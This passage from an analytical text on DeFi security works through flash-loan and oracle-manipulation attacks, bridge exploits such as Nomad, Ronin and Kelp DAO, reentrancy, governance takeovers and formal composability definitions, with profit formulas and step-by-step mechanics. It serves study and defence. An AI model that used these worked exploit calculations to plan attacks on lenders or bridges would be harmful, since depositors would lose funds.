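The attacker's choice of 5,500 and 1,300 ETH gives a profit of 1,172 ETH in this model, close to the real profit. The sale brought in 6,871 ETH, just above the 6,800 that the last constraint required. A standard numerical solver took 6.1 milliseconds on average to find the best amounts, 2,470 and 1,456 ETH, which would have made 2,779 ETH.

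The optimal deposit is 1,456 ETH, the largest that the third constraint allows, at which bZx would have spent all the ether it had to lend. The attacker should then have sold WBTC only until the pool's quote fell to 39.08, because any WBTC sold below that price cost more to buy back than it brought in. The quote would have reached that price after the sale of about 51 WBTC, but the attacker sold 112.

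The 18 February attack has three amounts to optimise, one for each purchase of sUSD. The solver kept the attacker's 3,518 ETH purchase at Synthetix but spent more than the attacker had on distorting the price, with 899 ETH on Uniswap and 547 ETH on Kyber. The modelled profit was 6,324 ETH, and the search took 12.9 milliseconds.

Qin and colleagues report that better-chosen amounts would have raised the profits from about $350,000 to $829,500 on 15 February, and from about $600,000 to $1.1 million on 18 February. The $1.1 million looks like the increase rather than the total. At their price of $282.91 per ETH, the total of 6,324 ETH would be worth about $1.8 million, which is $1.1 million more than the attacker made.

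When the researchers ran the improved attacks on private copies of Ethereum, they found that the model was somewhat optimistic. The 18 February version made 6,262 ETH but used 11.3 million gas, more than the 9.7 million a block could hold. With smaller trades that fitted into a block, it made 4,167 ETH. The 15 February version failed at the solver's amounts because of the model's approximations, so the researchers had to find the largest workable deposit at bZx, 1,344 ETH, by trial and error.

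Cao and colleagues object that the 39.08 was a later market price, which the attacker could not have known. They redo the calculation for the flash loan transaction alone, valuing the collateral left at Compound at the price Compound used. On that basis, the best possible profit is 2,914 ETH, compared with 1,446 ETH for the amounts the attacker chose. Their correction is right but hardly changes the result, since the attacker made only about half the possible profit under both calculations.

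The milliseconds cover only the easier part of the work. A person had already found which contracts to call and in what order, and the researchers had written each contract's rules as equations by hand. They note that the number of possible sequences grows very quickly as more contracts become available. Later automated search programs, such as *FlashSyn*, try to solve this problem.

Treating an attack as an optimisation problem also helps to explain why some repairs failed. After the early attacks, some projects limited how far a single trade could move a price. This limit adds a constraint, and the attacker can look for the best plan that satisfies it. Cao and colleagues give the example of Harvest, a service that invests deposits. It lost 26.6 million dollars in October 2020 to an attacker who stayed within the limit and repeated the trade.

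### What the loan contributed

Both flash loans were larger than the attackers needed. On 15 February the attacker used 6,800 of the 10,000 ETH, worth about 1.8 million dollars, and on 18 February 4,418 of the 7,500, worth about 1.25 million. Qin and colleagues conclude that more money would not have helped, because the other pools involved were too small. So anyone with two million dollars in ether could have carried out either attack without a flash loan. A failed attempt would not have lost them their ether, since the EVM undoes a failed transaction whoever owns the funds. With a flash loan, the attackers needed only enough money for the transaction fees, which were 132 and 119 dollars.

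bZx's weakness to false prices was public knowledge before the attacks. A security researcher known as samczsun, in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, had warned that bZx and another lender, DDEX, trusted exchange prices that someone could manipulate within one transaction, and that bZx could lose all its liquid funds. Kohli, in *Announcing DeFi Audits & The Holistic bZx Post-Mortem*, dates the warning to 30 September 2019 and says that bZx responded with a simple check on the price spread. According to OpenZeppelin (2020), a security firm, the 18 February attack got around that check. bZx needed a price that no single transaction could move.

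Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* makes a similar point, that the flash loans "worked as intended" and only supplied capital. The security company LevelBlue calls the term "flash loan attack" a bit of a misnomer for this reason. Flash loans played the same role in the other attacks of 2020. Cao and colleagues list nine attacks that used them, including the two on bZx, and classify five as oracle manipulation, two as price pumping followed by arbitrage, and two as reentrancy, the flaw in The DAO. More recently, the exchange Cetus lost 223 million dollars in May 2025. Zealynx's *Flash loan attacks* attributes the loss to an arithmetic overflow that borrowed money made profitable to exploit. An arithmetic overflow occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it.

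In all these cases the flaw would have existed without the loan, but only someone with enough capital could have exploited it. Voting is the hardest case for this view. Some projects let token holders change the rules by majority, and their designers may have relied on a majority being too expensive to buy. Qin and colleagues warned in 2020 that flash loans could make attacks on such votes worse, and an attacker later used one to win a vote at Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar token. Beanstalk's flaw was that it counted tokens someone had held for only a moment, but this was a reasonable way to count as long as nobody could borrow a majority that briefly.

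## How do attackers use false prices and false messages against code that runs as written?

bZx lost money to a false price on 18 February 2020 even though its lending formula was correct and would have produced a safe loan if the sUSD price had been accurate. In many exploits, the code gives the right output for its input, but the attacker controls the input. For a lender, this input is usually a price. A bridge releases or creates tokens on one blockchain after receiving a message about deposits on another, so its input is that message. A contract can read only its own blockchain, so it must rely on outside reports of what a token is worth elsewhere or what happened on another network.

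Many early DeFi incidents involved false prices. *Flash Crash for Cash* (Oosthoek, 2021) collected 20 security incidents from the first DeFi boom, including some weaknesses that researchers reported before anyone exploited them. Ten of the incidents involved several services used together, and in nine of those, the attack used money from a flash loan to target a price oracle.

### What it costs to move a price

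Take a constant-product pool with x dollars and y tokens, and call the fixed product K. The quoted price is x / y, and y is K / x, so the price is x² / K. It rises with the square of the dollars in the pool. To multiply the price by k, a buyer has to multiply the dollars by √k, which means adding

x(√k − 1).

If the pool has 1 million dollars on that side, quadrupling the price takes another 1 million dollars. The formula also fits the first bZx attack. The Uniswap pool held 2,818 ETH and the quoted price rose 8.99-fold, which should take about 5,630 ETH, and bZx spent 5,638 ETH.

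If the buyer sells the tokens back in the same transaction, they recover the million, less a few thousand dollars at a fee of 0.3% per trade. If arbitrageurs first return the quote to the market price, the buyer is left with tokens worth only x(1 − 1/√k). The loss is

x(√k − 1) − x(1 − 1/√k) = x(√k − 1)² / √k.

For a pool with 1 million dollars on one side, ignoring fees:

| Price multiplied by | Dollars needed | Loss if arbitrageurs trade first |
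| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 414,000 | 121,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 9 | 2,000,000 | 1,333,000 |
| 100 | 9,000,000 | 8,100,000 |

Now suppose a lender reads its price from this pool, requires a collateral ratio of c and has L dollars to lend. With the price k times too high, an attacker can borrow all of L against collateral whose true value is cL / k. They never repay, so they lose the collateral and whatever the distortion cost, D:

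profit = L − cL / k − D.

The attack is profitable when the attacker can borrow more than the true value of the collateral plus the cost of distorting the price. If the lender has 2 million dollars to lend, requires a 150% collateral ratio and accepts a quadrupled price, the attacker abandons collateral worth 750,000 dollars and gains 1.25 million before the cost of the distortion. That cost is a few thousand dollars if they can reverse the trade at once and 500,000 if they can't, so the attack is profitable either way. If the dollar side of the pool held 10 million, the attacker would lose money however far they raised the price, unless they could reverse the trade. A lender's safety therefore depends on the size of a pool that its own code does not control.

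Attackers can also post the tokens they have just bought as collateral, as in the second bZx attack. They can exploit a price that is too low as well. Chaos Labs, a risk-analysis firm, points out that an attacker can then borrow underpriced tokens worth more than their collateral.

### Mango Markets

The largest case to reach a criminal court involved Mango Markets, a lender and derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, and did not need a flash loan. Mango Markets had its own thinly traded token, MNGO. On 11 October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, a trader, opened two accounts there with about 5 million dollars in each. One sold the other perpetual futures on about 483 million MNGO at roughly 4 cents each. A perpetual future has no expiry date, and its buyer gains when the token's price rises and loses when it falls. Each one-cent rise in the price of MNGO therefore gave the buying account a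 paper profit of about 4.8 million dollars and the selling account an equal loss. The selling account's losses soon exceeded its funds.

Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the exchanges that Mango's oracle used for its price, raising the price more than tenfold in about half an hour. Mango's code counted his paper profit as collateral, although he owed that profit to himself through another account that couldn't pay it. He borrowed about 110 million dollars of other users' deposits against it and withdrew the money.

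Eisenberg publicly called this a legal trading strategy. Mango's token holders voted for a settlement in which he returned about 67 million dollars. Mango Labs, the company associated with the project, later sued him for 47 million. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*, his lawyers replied that the vote had settled the matter, which raised the question of whether a vote of token holders can bind anyone.

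In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three verdicts. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not connected the trades closely enough with New York, which left open whether the trades were lawful. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a falsehood and he found none. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he reasoned that Mango had no terms of service, that nothing at trial showed its "borrow" function created a duty to repay, and that the platform measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated its value.

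Prosecutors appealed. In a brief of 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they had repaid. They also compared Mango's code to the software a bank uses to approve loans. As far as public reports show, the appeals court has not ruled.

The user guide makes it harder to argue that borrowers had no obligations. It does less to weaken the judge's point about the collateral, because Eisenberg never told the platform what MNGO was worth. He changed the price elsewhere, and Mango's code read it, so the vacated manipulation charge describes what he did better than fraud does. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) observes that, under the ruling, Mango's design could shape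 what its users were entitled to expect of each other, but the judge did not treat it as relevant to whether someone may move prices on other exchanges. The ruling therefore gives "code is law" less support than the acquittal suggests.

### Averages over time

The usual defence against a distorted pool is a time-weighted average price, or TWAP. The exchange contract keeps a running total of each price multiplied by the number of seconds it lasted. To get a 30-minute average, a lender divides the growth in this total over the last 30 minutes by 1,800 seconds. A price that appears and disappears within one transaction lasts for zero seconds and adds nothing, so a flash loan can't affect the average. To move the average, the attacker has to leave their own money in the pool until the next block, when arbitrageurs can trade against it.

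*TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) showed that an attack in a single block costs less than holding a false price for the whole window. People had generally assumed that the cost would grow in proportion to the length of the window. To double a 30-minute average by holding the price, an attacker would keep it doubled for all 150 blocks. In the pool above, they would lose 121,000 dollars to arbitrageurs in each block, or 18.2 million in total. But an ordinary average of 150 prices also doubles if just one of them is 151 times the true price, and the pool formula gives a loss of about 10.4 million dollars at k = 151. This loss grows roughly with the square root of the window, so a window four times as long only about doubles it.

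Their second result concerns block producers who get several blocks in a row. A validator who distorts the price in the last transaction of one block and also produces the next can reverse the trade before anyone else acts and recover nearly all the money. *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, warns that this became easier when Ethereum moved to proof of stake, under which validators produce blocks roughly in proportion to the ether they have committed. An operator with 20% of the blocks would get two in a row nearly 290 times a day. The lender Euler moved several of its markets from average prices to Chainlink, a network of outside price reporters.

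Uniswap's third version uses a geometric mean, in which a single extreme price counts for much less. An attacker who controls one block out of 150 would have to raise the price by a factor of 2¹⁵⁰ to double the mean. ChainSecurity, an auditing firm, finds this version much more resilient to single-block attacks but notes that an attacker who controls more blocks needs far less capital. With ten blocks the factor is about 33,000, and with thirty it is 32, which takes less than 5 million dollars in the example pool.

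Averages over short windows are much cheaper to attack. *TWAP interval too short*, an audit finding by Zellic, describes a project that averaged Uniswap v3 prices over 60 seconds, or about five blocks. To double the geometric mean of five prices by changing the price in one block, an attacker would have to raise that price 32-fold, and would lose about $3.8 million in the example pool. Zellic rated the flaw's severity high but its likelihood low. In April 2022, though, an attacker took about $15.6 million from the lender Inverse Finance by driving up the price of the lender's token in a pool with little liquidity, then borrowing against a short-window average in the next block, before arbitrageurs had corrected the price.

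A long window has the opposite fault, because the average lags behind real changes. Suppose a token's market price suddenly halves. For the next 15 minutes, a 30-minute average stays more than 1.5 times the market price. If the required collateral ratio is 150%, anyone can profit during that time without manipulating the price, by depositing the token, borrowing the maximum and never repaying the loan.

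*Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the time-weighted average price (TWAP) with a median over time, which doesn't move until more than half of the prices in the window are false. An exact median uses about three times as much gas as a TWAP because the contract has to store every price, so Ormer estimates it with a small, fixed amount of storage. On 4.13 million prices from real pools, Ormer had a 15.3% smaller average error than a TWAP and 49.3% less delay. But it assumes a limit on how many prices in the window an attacker can falsify, and a validator who controls enough blocks, or a trader rich enough to hold the price up, could exceed that limit.

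### Medians of several feeds, and borrowing caps

A median can also combine prices from different reporters, as Maker's does. Halborn, a security firm, notes that such feeds need some honest reporters, because if all of them collude, nobody is left to expose the false price. Mango lost its money without any collusion. Its feeds reported real trades from several exchanges, but MNGO was so thinly traded that one buyer could move its price on all of them together. A median helps only if an attacker has to pay separately to corrupt most of the feeds, and several feeds on one small market may cost little more to corrupt than one.

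Price feeds can also stop updating. When the token LUNA collapsed in May 2022, Chainlink's feed for it halted at about 10 cents while the market price fell to a small fraction of a cent. People bought LUNA for almost nothing, deposited it at the lender Venus, which still valued it at the old price, and borrowed about 11 million dollars that they had no reason to repay.

A borrowing cap limits L, the amount that anyone can borrow against a given token. Under the profit formula, no price distortion is profitable if L is less than about 48% of the dollar side of the pool, assuming a required ratio of 150% and arbitrageurs who trade before the attacker can reverse the trade. A lender that reads its price from the million-dollar pool would therefore be safe with a cap of $480,000. If the attacker can reverse the trade, the attack is still profitable and the cap only limits the damage.

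The calculation depends on things the lender doesn't control. A pool's suppliers can withdraw their money at any time, and a cap that was safe before may then be far too high. If several lenders use the same price, an attacker can distort it once and borrow from all of them, so the relevant L is the sum of their caps. Small caps also make a lender less useful to honest borrowers, who would rather go where they can borrow more. Mango let one person build a position large enough to borrow most of what its users had deposited.

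### How a bridge learns about another blockchain

Most bridges lock tokens on one blockchain and mint copies on another. A user who wants to use ether on a second network sends it to an escrow contract on Ethereum. A message about the deposit then goes to a contract on the second network, which creates the same number of copies for the user. To get the ether back, the user burns (destroys) the copies, and a message to Ethereum makes the escrow release it. The invariant is that the escrow holds one original for every copy.

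The escrow contract cannot directly detect the burn, so the bridge's security depends on who attests to it. Some bridges accept a message once enough members of a fixed group have signed it. Others accept a claim from one party but wait so that watchers can dispute it. A contract can also check the other blockchain's records using a light client, a program that verifies the signatures of that blockchain's validators, but this uses more gas and needs new code for each pair of networks. LayerZero, a widely used messaging system, lets each application choose its own set of verifiers, as OAK Research explains in its account of the Kelp DAO attack.

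A false message is more dangerous than a false price in one respect. An attacker must spend more money to raise a price further, but forging a message that 100,000 tokens were burned costs the same as forging a message that one was. A single forgery can therefore empty an escrow, unless the contract limits how much it releases per hour.

### Nomad accepts messages that nobody has proven

Nomad's bridge made claims wait for 30 minutes before it acted on them. Releasing tokens took two steps:

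1. Someone proved a message by showing that it belonged to a batch Nomad had signed. The contract stored the batch's fingerprint, called a root, next to the message.
2. Someone called the function `process`, which looked up the root stored for that message, checked that the root was an accepted one whose waiting period had ended, and carried the message out.

Storage in a Solidity contract reads as zero until someone writes to it. For an unproven message, the lookup in step 2 returned zero, and `process` should have rejected the message because zero is not the root of any batch. But when Nomad's developers upgraded the contract in June 2022, they initialised it with zero as an accepted root. From then on, every unproven message passed the check.

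On 1 August 2022 an attacker noticed the bug, and the thefts that followed took about 190 million dollars. Most of the people involved did not need to understand the bug. They copied a successful transaction, replaced the recipient's address with their own and sent it again. Some said they were rescuing the money and gave it back.

Each part of Nomad's code was reasonable on its own. Starting a new contract with an empty root makes sense when no messages exist yet, and Solidity documents its default value of zero. But testing the rule "process only a message that someone has proven" with a single unproven message would have exposed the flaw. Wormhole, another bridge, had lost about 320 million dollars in February 2022 through a different verification flaw. Its Solana contract did not properly check that the real system program had verified the signatures, so an attacker supplied a fake verification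 and minted 120,000 unbacked copies of ether.

### Ronin loses its signers' keys

Ronin, a network built for the game Axie Infinity, had no such flaw. Its bridge released tokens when five of nine validators signed, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. In March 2022 attackers broke into the company's systems and stole the signing keys for those four. They got a fifth signature from the validator of Axie DAO, the game's community organisation, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. Sky Mavis stopped using the arrangement that December, but the permission stayed in place. The attackers signed two withdrawals, for 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million dollars in USDC (a dollar token), worth around 600 million dollars together. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw 5,000 ETH. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus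 Group.

By the definition used here, Nomad and Wormhole were exploits and Ronin was a theft of keys. *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026), from the security company Hypernative, groups all three as losses to "multisig compromises and validator exploits", a description that fits only Ronin. The Nomad and Wormhole attackers used no one else's secrets, and a change to the code would have stopped them. Ronin's contract worked as intended when it received five valid signatures, so proving it correct would not have prevented the theft. More independent signers would have made the attack harder, because nine validators offer little protection when one company can sign for five of them.

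### Kelp DAO and the forged burn

The attack on Kelp DAO on 18 April 2026 falls between the two kinds. Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents ether it stakes for holders. It kept the original tokens in escrow on Ethereum, with copies on other networks, and sent messages between the networks through LayerZero. Rekt's *KelpDao* reproduces the settings for the route from Unichain, one of these networks, to Ethereum. They required one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the messaging system, and allowed for no others.

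A verifier finds out what happened on another blockchain by querying nodes that follow it. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) describes the attack as follows:

1. The attackers obtained the list of nodes that the verifier queried.
2. They broke into two of them and replaced the software. The new version reported a false event to the verifier and the truth to everyone else, including LayerZero's own monitoring.
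3. They flooded the other nodes with traffic until the verifier fell back on the two they controlled.
4. The verifier confirmed a message about a burn that had never happened, and the escrow on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, worth about 290 million dollars.

Kelp paused its contracts about 46 minutes later, which blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). LayerZero has preliminarily attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group.

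LayerZero, an interested party, blames Kelp. It says that it had advised Kelp to use several verifiers, that its protocol "functioned exactly as intended" and that no other application on the protocol was affected. Whale Alert's *Kelp DAO disputes LayerZero post‑mortem* (2026) reports that Kelp disputes this and blames LayerZero's default settings. LayerZero's advice was right, since an independent second verifier would probably have refused to confirm the message. But LayerZero also ran the only verifier in an arrangement it considered unsafe, and only after the theft did it announce that it would stop signing for applications that use a single verifier. The developer Banteg, whom Rekt quotes, objects to LayerZero calling the method "poisoning", because the attack came from inside the trusted system.

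Consulting several nodes keeps a service running when some are down, but it protects against false answers only if the service refuses to act until enough nodes agree. Here the verifier apparently accepted the answers of whichever nodes still responded, so the attackers could use an outage to get a forged message accepted. Adding verifiers has a similar limit, because two that query the same nodes can both be wrong at once.

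Runtime Verification, a firm that sells mathematical checking of contracts, agrees that the escrow contract "did exactly what it was designed to do" and describes the theft as the compromise of a single signer. LayerZero says the attackers never took the verifier's key, and that the verifier signed a false statement it had no way to recognise. Kelp's case resembles Ronin's because somebody broke into computers outside the contracts. It also resembles a price attack because the verifier's code ran as written on false data. Anyone looking for a weak bridge could see on the public ledger that Kelp's required only one verifier.

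### The debt left at Aave

The attackers deposited the stolen rsETH at Aave, the largest lender of this kind, and borrowed large amounts of WETH, a token form of ether, against it. This meant they did not have to find buyers for 116,500 rsETH. Aave's code treated the stolen tokens like any other rsETH.

Whale Alert put the stolen tokens at about 18% of all rsETH, which implies a total of roughly 647,000. Hypernative puts them at 74% of the escrow, which would then have held about 157,000. The release left about 41,000 originals to back 157,000 copies. If Kelp spread the loss over every holder, 763,000 tokens would share the ether that had backed 647,000, and each would be worth about 15% less. If only the holders of copies bore it, they would lose 74% and everyone else nothing. Aave accepted rsETH as collateral on Ethereum and several other networks, so its own losses depended on how Kelp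 divided the loss. *Aave Reports on rsETH Exploit Fallout and Potential Bad Debt Risks* (Miller, 2026) gives Aave's estimate as between $123.7 million and $230.1 million, and reports Aave's statement that its contracts were not at fault.

Aave froze its rsETH markets, but depositors still withdrew more than 10 billion dollars, according to Whale Alert. They had reason to hurry because anyone who left before Aave decided who would cover the bad debt could avoid paying a share of it. LayerZero's claim that the damage had not spread was accurate only for assets that use its messaging system. On 21 April, Arbitrum's Security Council, which has emergency powers over one of the networks the attackers had used, moved 30,766 ETH linked to the attackers into a frozen wallet, about a quarter of the value they had taken.

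## How can contracts that are each sound fail in combination?

Aave's code handled the stolen rsETH as intended, but Aave's depositors still faced a loss because of a setting in Kelp's bridge. Composability lets developers on Ethereum build many new services out of existing ones, which are commonly nicknamed "money legos". Cao and colleagues report that 63 such services held about 26.5 billion dollars in January 2021, thirty times as much as a year earlier.

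Two contracts connect through an interface, which lists function names and the types of their inputs and outputs but does not cover everything that matters about how the contracts work together. ERC-20, the usual interface for tokens, includes a function that moves tokens from one account to another, but it does not specify which other programs may run during the transfer. Developers of a lending contract that calls this function must therefore make assumptions about what can run, which they rarely write down. An assumption may hold for every token in use when the lending contract launches and fail for the next one it accepts.

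### A token that calls its owner's code

On 19 April 2020 an attacker took about 24 million dollars (Li, Bu and colleagues, *Security Analysis of DeFi*, 2022) from Lendf.Me, a lender run by the dForce project. One of the tokens it accepted, imBTC, followed a newer standard, ERC-777, which lets a transfer notify the people involved by running code they have registered. A wallet can use this to react to a payment, for example. As Li and colleagues point out, the notification also gives them control in the middle of the transaction.

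Lendf.Me's deposit function read the user's recorded balance, asked the token contract to move the new tokens in, and then wrote down the old balance plus the deposit. Suppose an attacker already has 100 tokens there and deposits 1 more:

| | Recorded balance | Attacker's tokens at the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The function reads the old balance, 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The token contract notifies the attacker's code, which withdraws 100 | 0 | 0 |
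| The token moves, and the function writes 100 + 1 | 101 | 1 |

By repeating this, the attacker built up a large recorded deposit with almost nothing behind it, and borrowed other users' money against it. The lender's code assumed that no one else's program would run during a token transfer, and imBTC broke that assumption by following its token standard. Both contracts worked properly in ordinary use, the lender with ordinary tokens and imBTC in ordinary wallets.

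The lender was arguably not sound on its own, because four years after The DAO, developers knew to update records before running anyone else's code. If the function had recorded 101 before moving the token, the attacker's withdrawal would have reduced that figure and the books would have balanced. Collecting a deposit before crediting it seems cautious, and it is harmless as long as tokens don't call other contracts.

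The attacker can also write the contract that breaks the assumption. In December 2021 the investment service Grim Finance lost 30 million dollars to an attacker whose contract called Grim's deposit function again before the first call had finished. Li and colleagues explain that this gave the attacker several receipts for one deposit.

### A price read in the middle of a withdrawal

The usual defence is the lock that Buterin suggested, which blocks new calls to a contract's functions until the current call finishes. Developers put it on functions that change records but tend to leave it off functions that only report something, such as a price, because these change nothing.

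Take a simplified pool with 100 ETH and 100 units of a token worth 1 ETH each. It has issued 200 shares, and it reports the price of a share as its holdings divided by the number of shares. Someone withdraws 180 shares. The pool cancels the shares, sends 90 ETH, which runs the recipient's code, and then sends 90 tokens:

| | Holdings, in ETH | Shares | Reported price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the withdrawal | 200 | 200 | 1 |
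| After the pool sends the ether | 110 | 20 | 5.5 |
| After the pool sends the tokens | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The recipient's code runs at the moment shown in the middle row. If a lender accepts these shares at the reported price and requires 150% collateral, an attacker who had already deposited 10 shares with the lender can borrow 36.7 ETH. A moment later the shares are worth 10 ETH, so the attacker has no reason to repay and the loss falls on the lender rather than the pool.

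Security researchers call this read-only reentrancy. *SmartReco* (2024), a paper on detecting it, notes that in ordinary reentrancy the misused function and the victim belong to the same application, whereas here the victim is in another one. In its example, the withdrawal function and the function that loses money both have locks, but the reporting function has none. In February 2023, dForce, the project behind Lendf.Me, lost more than 3 million dollars to such an attack through a price it read from a pool on the exchange Curve.

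The lender's code assumed that the pool's reported price described a finished state, but the pool handed over control halfway through a withdrawal. To fix this, the pool can make its price function fail while the lock is on, or the lender can call one of the pool's locked functions before reading the price, since that call will fail if a withdrawal is in progress. According to *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026), checking tools do worse on this variant because they have to reason about several functions at once, including ones that change no records.

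### A majority borrowed for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a token meant to be worth a dollar, and people who deposited certain tokens with it could vote on changes to its code. A function named `emergencyCommit` let a change take effect after 24 hours if about two-thirds of the votes supported it. In April 2022 an attacker filed a proposal, waited a day and did everything else in a single transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker took flash loans of about 1 billion dollars, used them to gain roughly 80% of the votes, passed the proposal, moved the project's funds out and repaid the loans. The loss was about 182 million dollars, and press reports at the time put the attacker's profit at around 80 million.

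The one-day wait was supposed to let other voters read the proposal, but the proposal pointed to an address that had no code yet. On Ethereum, a programmer can work out a contract's address before deploying it, so the attacker published the address on the first day and deployed the code only in the final transaction.

Beanstalk's voting code relied on a large majority being expensive to acquire. Ordinarily, anyone who bought enough tokens to win a vote would also bear most of the losses it caused. Flash lenders' contracts removed both obstacles, because a borrower pays only a fee and no longer holds the tokens when their price falls. At the 0.09% fee Aave charged in 2020, borrowing $1 billion would cost $900,000. Beanstalk's developers could have foreseen this, because *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues, 2020) had shown how an attacker could use flash loans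 to win Maker's votes.

*Clockwork Finance* uses software to find when a borrower can force a proposal through a simple majority vote. The condition is x > z − y, where x is the number of tokens available to borrow, y the number already committed in favour of the proposal and z the number committed against it. Under a two-thirds rule like Beanstalk's, the condition becomes x ≥ 2z − y. Neither condition depends on the price of the tokens.

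The same paper describes a smaller loss with the same cause. In 2022 the owners of a collection of digital artworks could claim free ApeCoin tokens, and the contract checked only who held each artwork at the time of the claim. An attacker borrowed tokens that could be exchanged for artworks in a shared vault, took the artworks out, claimed the ApeCoin, put the artworks back and repaid the loan. This brought in about 1.1 million dollars.

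Who pays for such failures can depend on whether they count as bugs. Nexus Mutual, an insurance project, had covered bZx's users against coding faults but not design faults. After some debate it paid out for the February 2020 attack, reasoning that bZx's developers had intended to check the price and a coding error let the attacker past the check. Beanstalk's depositors would have had a weaker claim on those terms, because its code counted the votes as it was written to.

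### Extractable value

To say precisely when two contracts are unsafe together, *Clockwork Finance* uses its measure of extractable value, the most that a player can gain from a given state. With b(s, P) again for player P's balance in state s, counted in ether,

EV(P, B, s) = max [b(s′, P) − b(s, P)].

Here B is a set of valid sequences of blocks, s′ is the state that a given sequence leads to, and the maximum is over all sequences in B. If B contains every sequence that P could assemble as a block producer, the result is called miner-extractable value, or MEV. Later authors mostly say "maximal" instead of "miner". Since a block producer can do whatever an ordinary user can, MEV covers ordinary attackers too.

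Now someone adds a contract C to the state s. *Clockwork Finance* calls C ε-composable if

MEV(P, s + C) ≤ (1 + ε) MEV(P, s).

With ε = 0, adding the contract must not increase the extractable value at all. A larger ε tolerates a proportional increase.

*A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* gives an example in which the test fails. A constant-product exchange holds 600 ETH and 600 units of a token T, whose market price is 1 ETH. The other contract is an option whose seller has locked up 10 ETH. A buyer who pays the seller 1 ETH can claim the 10 ETH if T's price reaches 2 ETH before a deadline. The option reads that price from the exchange.

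Alone, the exchange offers no profit, because its quote matches the market. If the option took its price from an honest reporter who says 1 ETH, buying it would only lose the fee, so the best strategy would be to do nothing. Each contract's extractable value is zero. An attacker with 301 ETH can use them together, ignoring trading fees:

| | Attacker holds | Exchange holds | Price of T in ETH | Option holds |
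| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 301 ETH | 600 ETH, 600 T | 1 | 10 ETH |
| Buy the option | 300 ETH | 600 ETH, 600 T | 1 | 10 ETH |
| Buy T with 300 ETH | 200 T | 900 ETH, 400 T | 2.25 | 10 ETH |
| Claim the payout | 10 ETH, 200 T | 900 ETH, 400 T | 2.25 | 0 |
| Sell the 200 T | 310 ETH | 600 ETH, 600 T | 1 | 0 |

The pair yields 9 ETH. This is more than (1 + ε) × 0 for every tolerance ε, so the option is not composable here.

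Whether the attack is profitable depends on the attacker's funds, the order of transactions and the size of the pool. Pushing the price to 2 takes about 249 ETH, so an attacker with only 200 ETH and no flash loan could extract nothing. A block producer may need less, because they can place other people's purchases of T before their own claim for the payout and other people's sales after it. With a 0.3% trading fee, pushing the price to 2 and back costs about 1 ETH in this pool. That cost would exceed the 9 ETH gain only if each side of the pool were worth over about 5,000 ETH.

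*Clockwork Finance* also applied its definition to real contracts, calculating what a block producer could have earned if Maker had taken its prices from Uniswap instead of from outside reporters. By reordering trades to push borrowers below their collateral requirement and then liquidating them, the producer could have extracted $542,827 from the 20 blocks with the largest liquidations. The case was hypothetical, but more than 60 projects had proposed or adopted a similar arrangement.

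### Whose loss should count

The definition measures the whole system's extractable value, and *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* objects that this can pass unsafe contracts and fail ones that work as intended. Suppose an attacker could already take 10 ETH from existing contracts. A new contract also holds 10 ETH, but taking it destroys the old opportunity. The total is still 10, so the new contract passes with ε = 0 even though its users can lose everything. Conversely, an airdrop that gives its balance to anyone who asks will fail because it adds extractable value on purpose. A second copy of the same exchange also fails whenever the two quote different prices, since traders can profit from the difference, which is a trade designers want to happen.

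The alternative looks only at the contracts being added. Write L(C, D) for the most that an attacker can make the contracts C lose by calling only the contracts in D. C is safe to add if

L(C, every contract) = L(C, C).

An attacker who can also call every other contract must not be able to do more damage than one who can call only C. The researchers call this condition MEV non-interference, and a first version appeared in *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (2023). The idea comes from computer security, where non-interference means that secret inputs do not affect what an outsider can observe.

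The option fails this test. An attacker who can call only the option cannot make it lose anything, because the price stays at 1, but one who can also call the exchange can make it lose 10 ETH. (The attacker gains only 9 ETH because the fee went to the seller.) If the option reads a price that only an honest owner can set, the attacker can cause the same loss with or without the exchange, so the option passes. The airdrop also passes, because an attacker can empty it without using other contracts.

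This definition matches the concerns of someone about to deploy a contract much better, and it shows them which dependency to replace. But it misses harm to the users of contracts that hold no money of their own, such as a router that sends trades to the exchange with the best quote. These contracts always pass because they have no money to lose, even if their users get terrible prices.

The model behind it also excludes two of the three cases described above. It forbids contracts from calling each other in a circle and assumes that moving a token runs no code. At Lendf.Me, the lender called the token contract, which called the attacker's contract, which called the lender. So a contract could satisfy the condition and still lose money to a token callback or a price read halfway through a withdrawal. The definition in *Clockwork Finance* does not exclude such attacks, but its software can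 find them only if someone has included the callbacks in each contract's hand-written model.

### Contracts that nobody has written yet

A contract that is safe today can become unsafe when someone deploys another one. *Clockwork Finance* warns that developers therefore don't fully control the security of their own contracts, and notes that attackers can deploy new contracts to make existing ones unsafe. For example, a trader on an exchange can deploy a contract that bribes block producers to arrange transactions in the trader's favour. This can leave the exchange's other users worse off without any change to the exchange's code.

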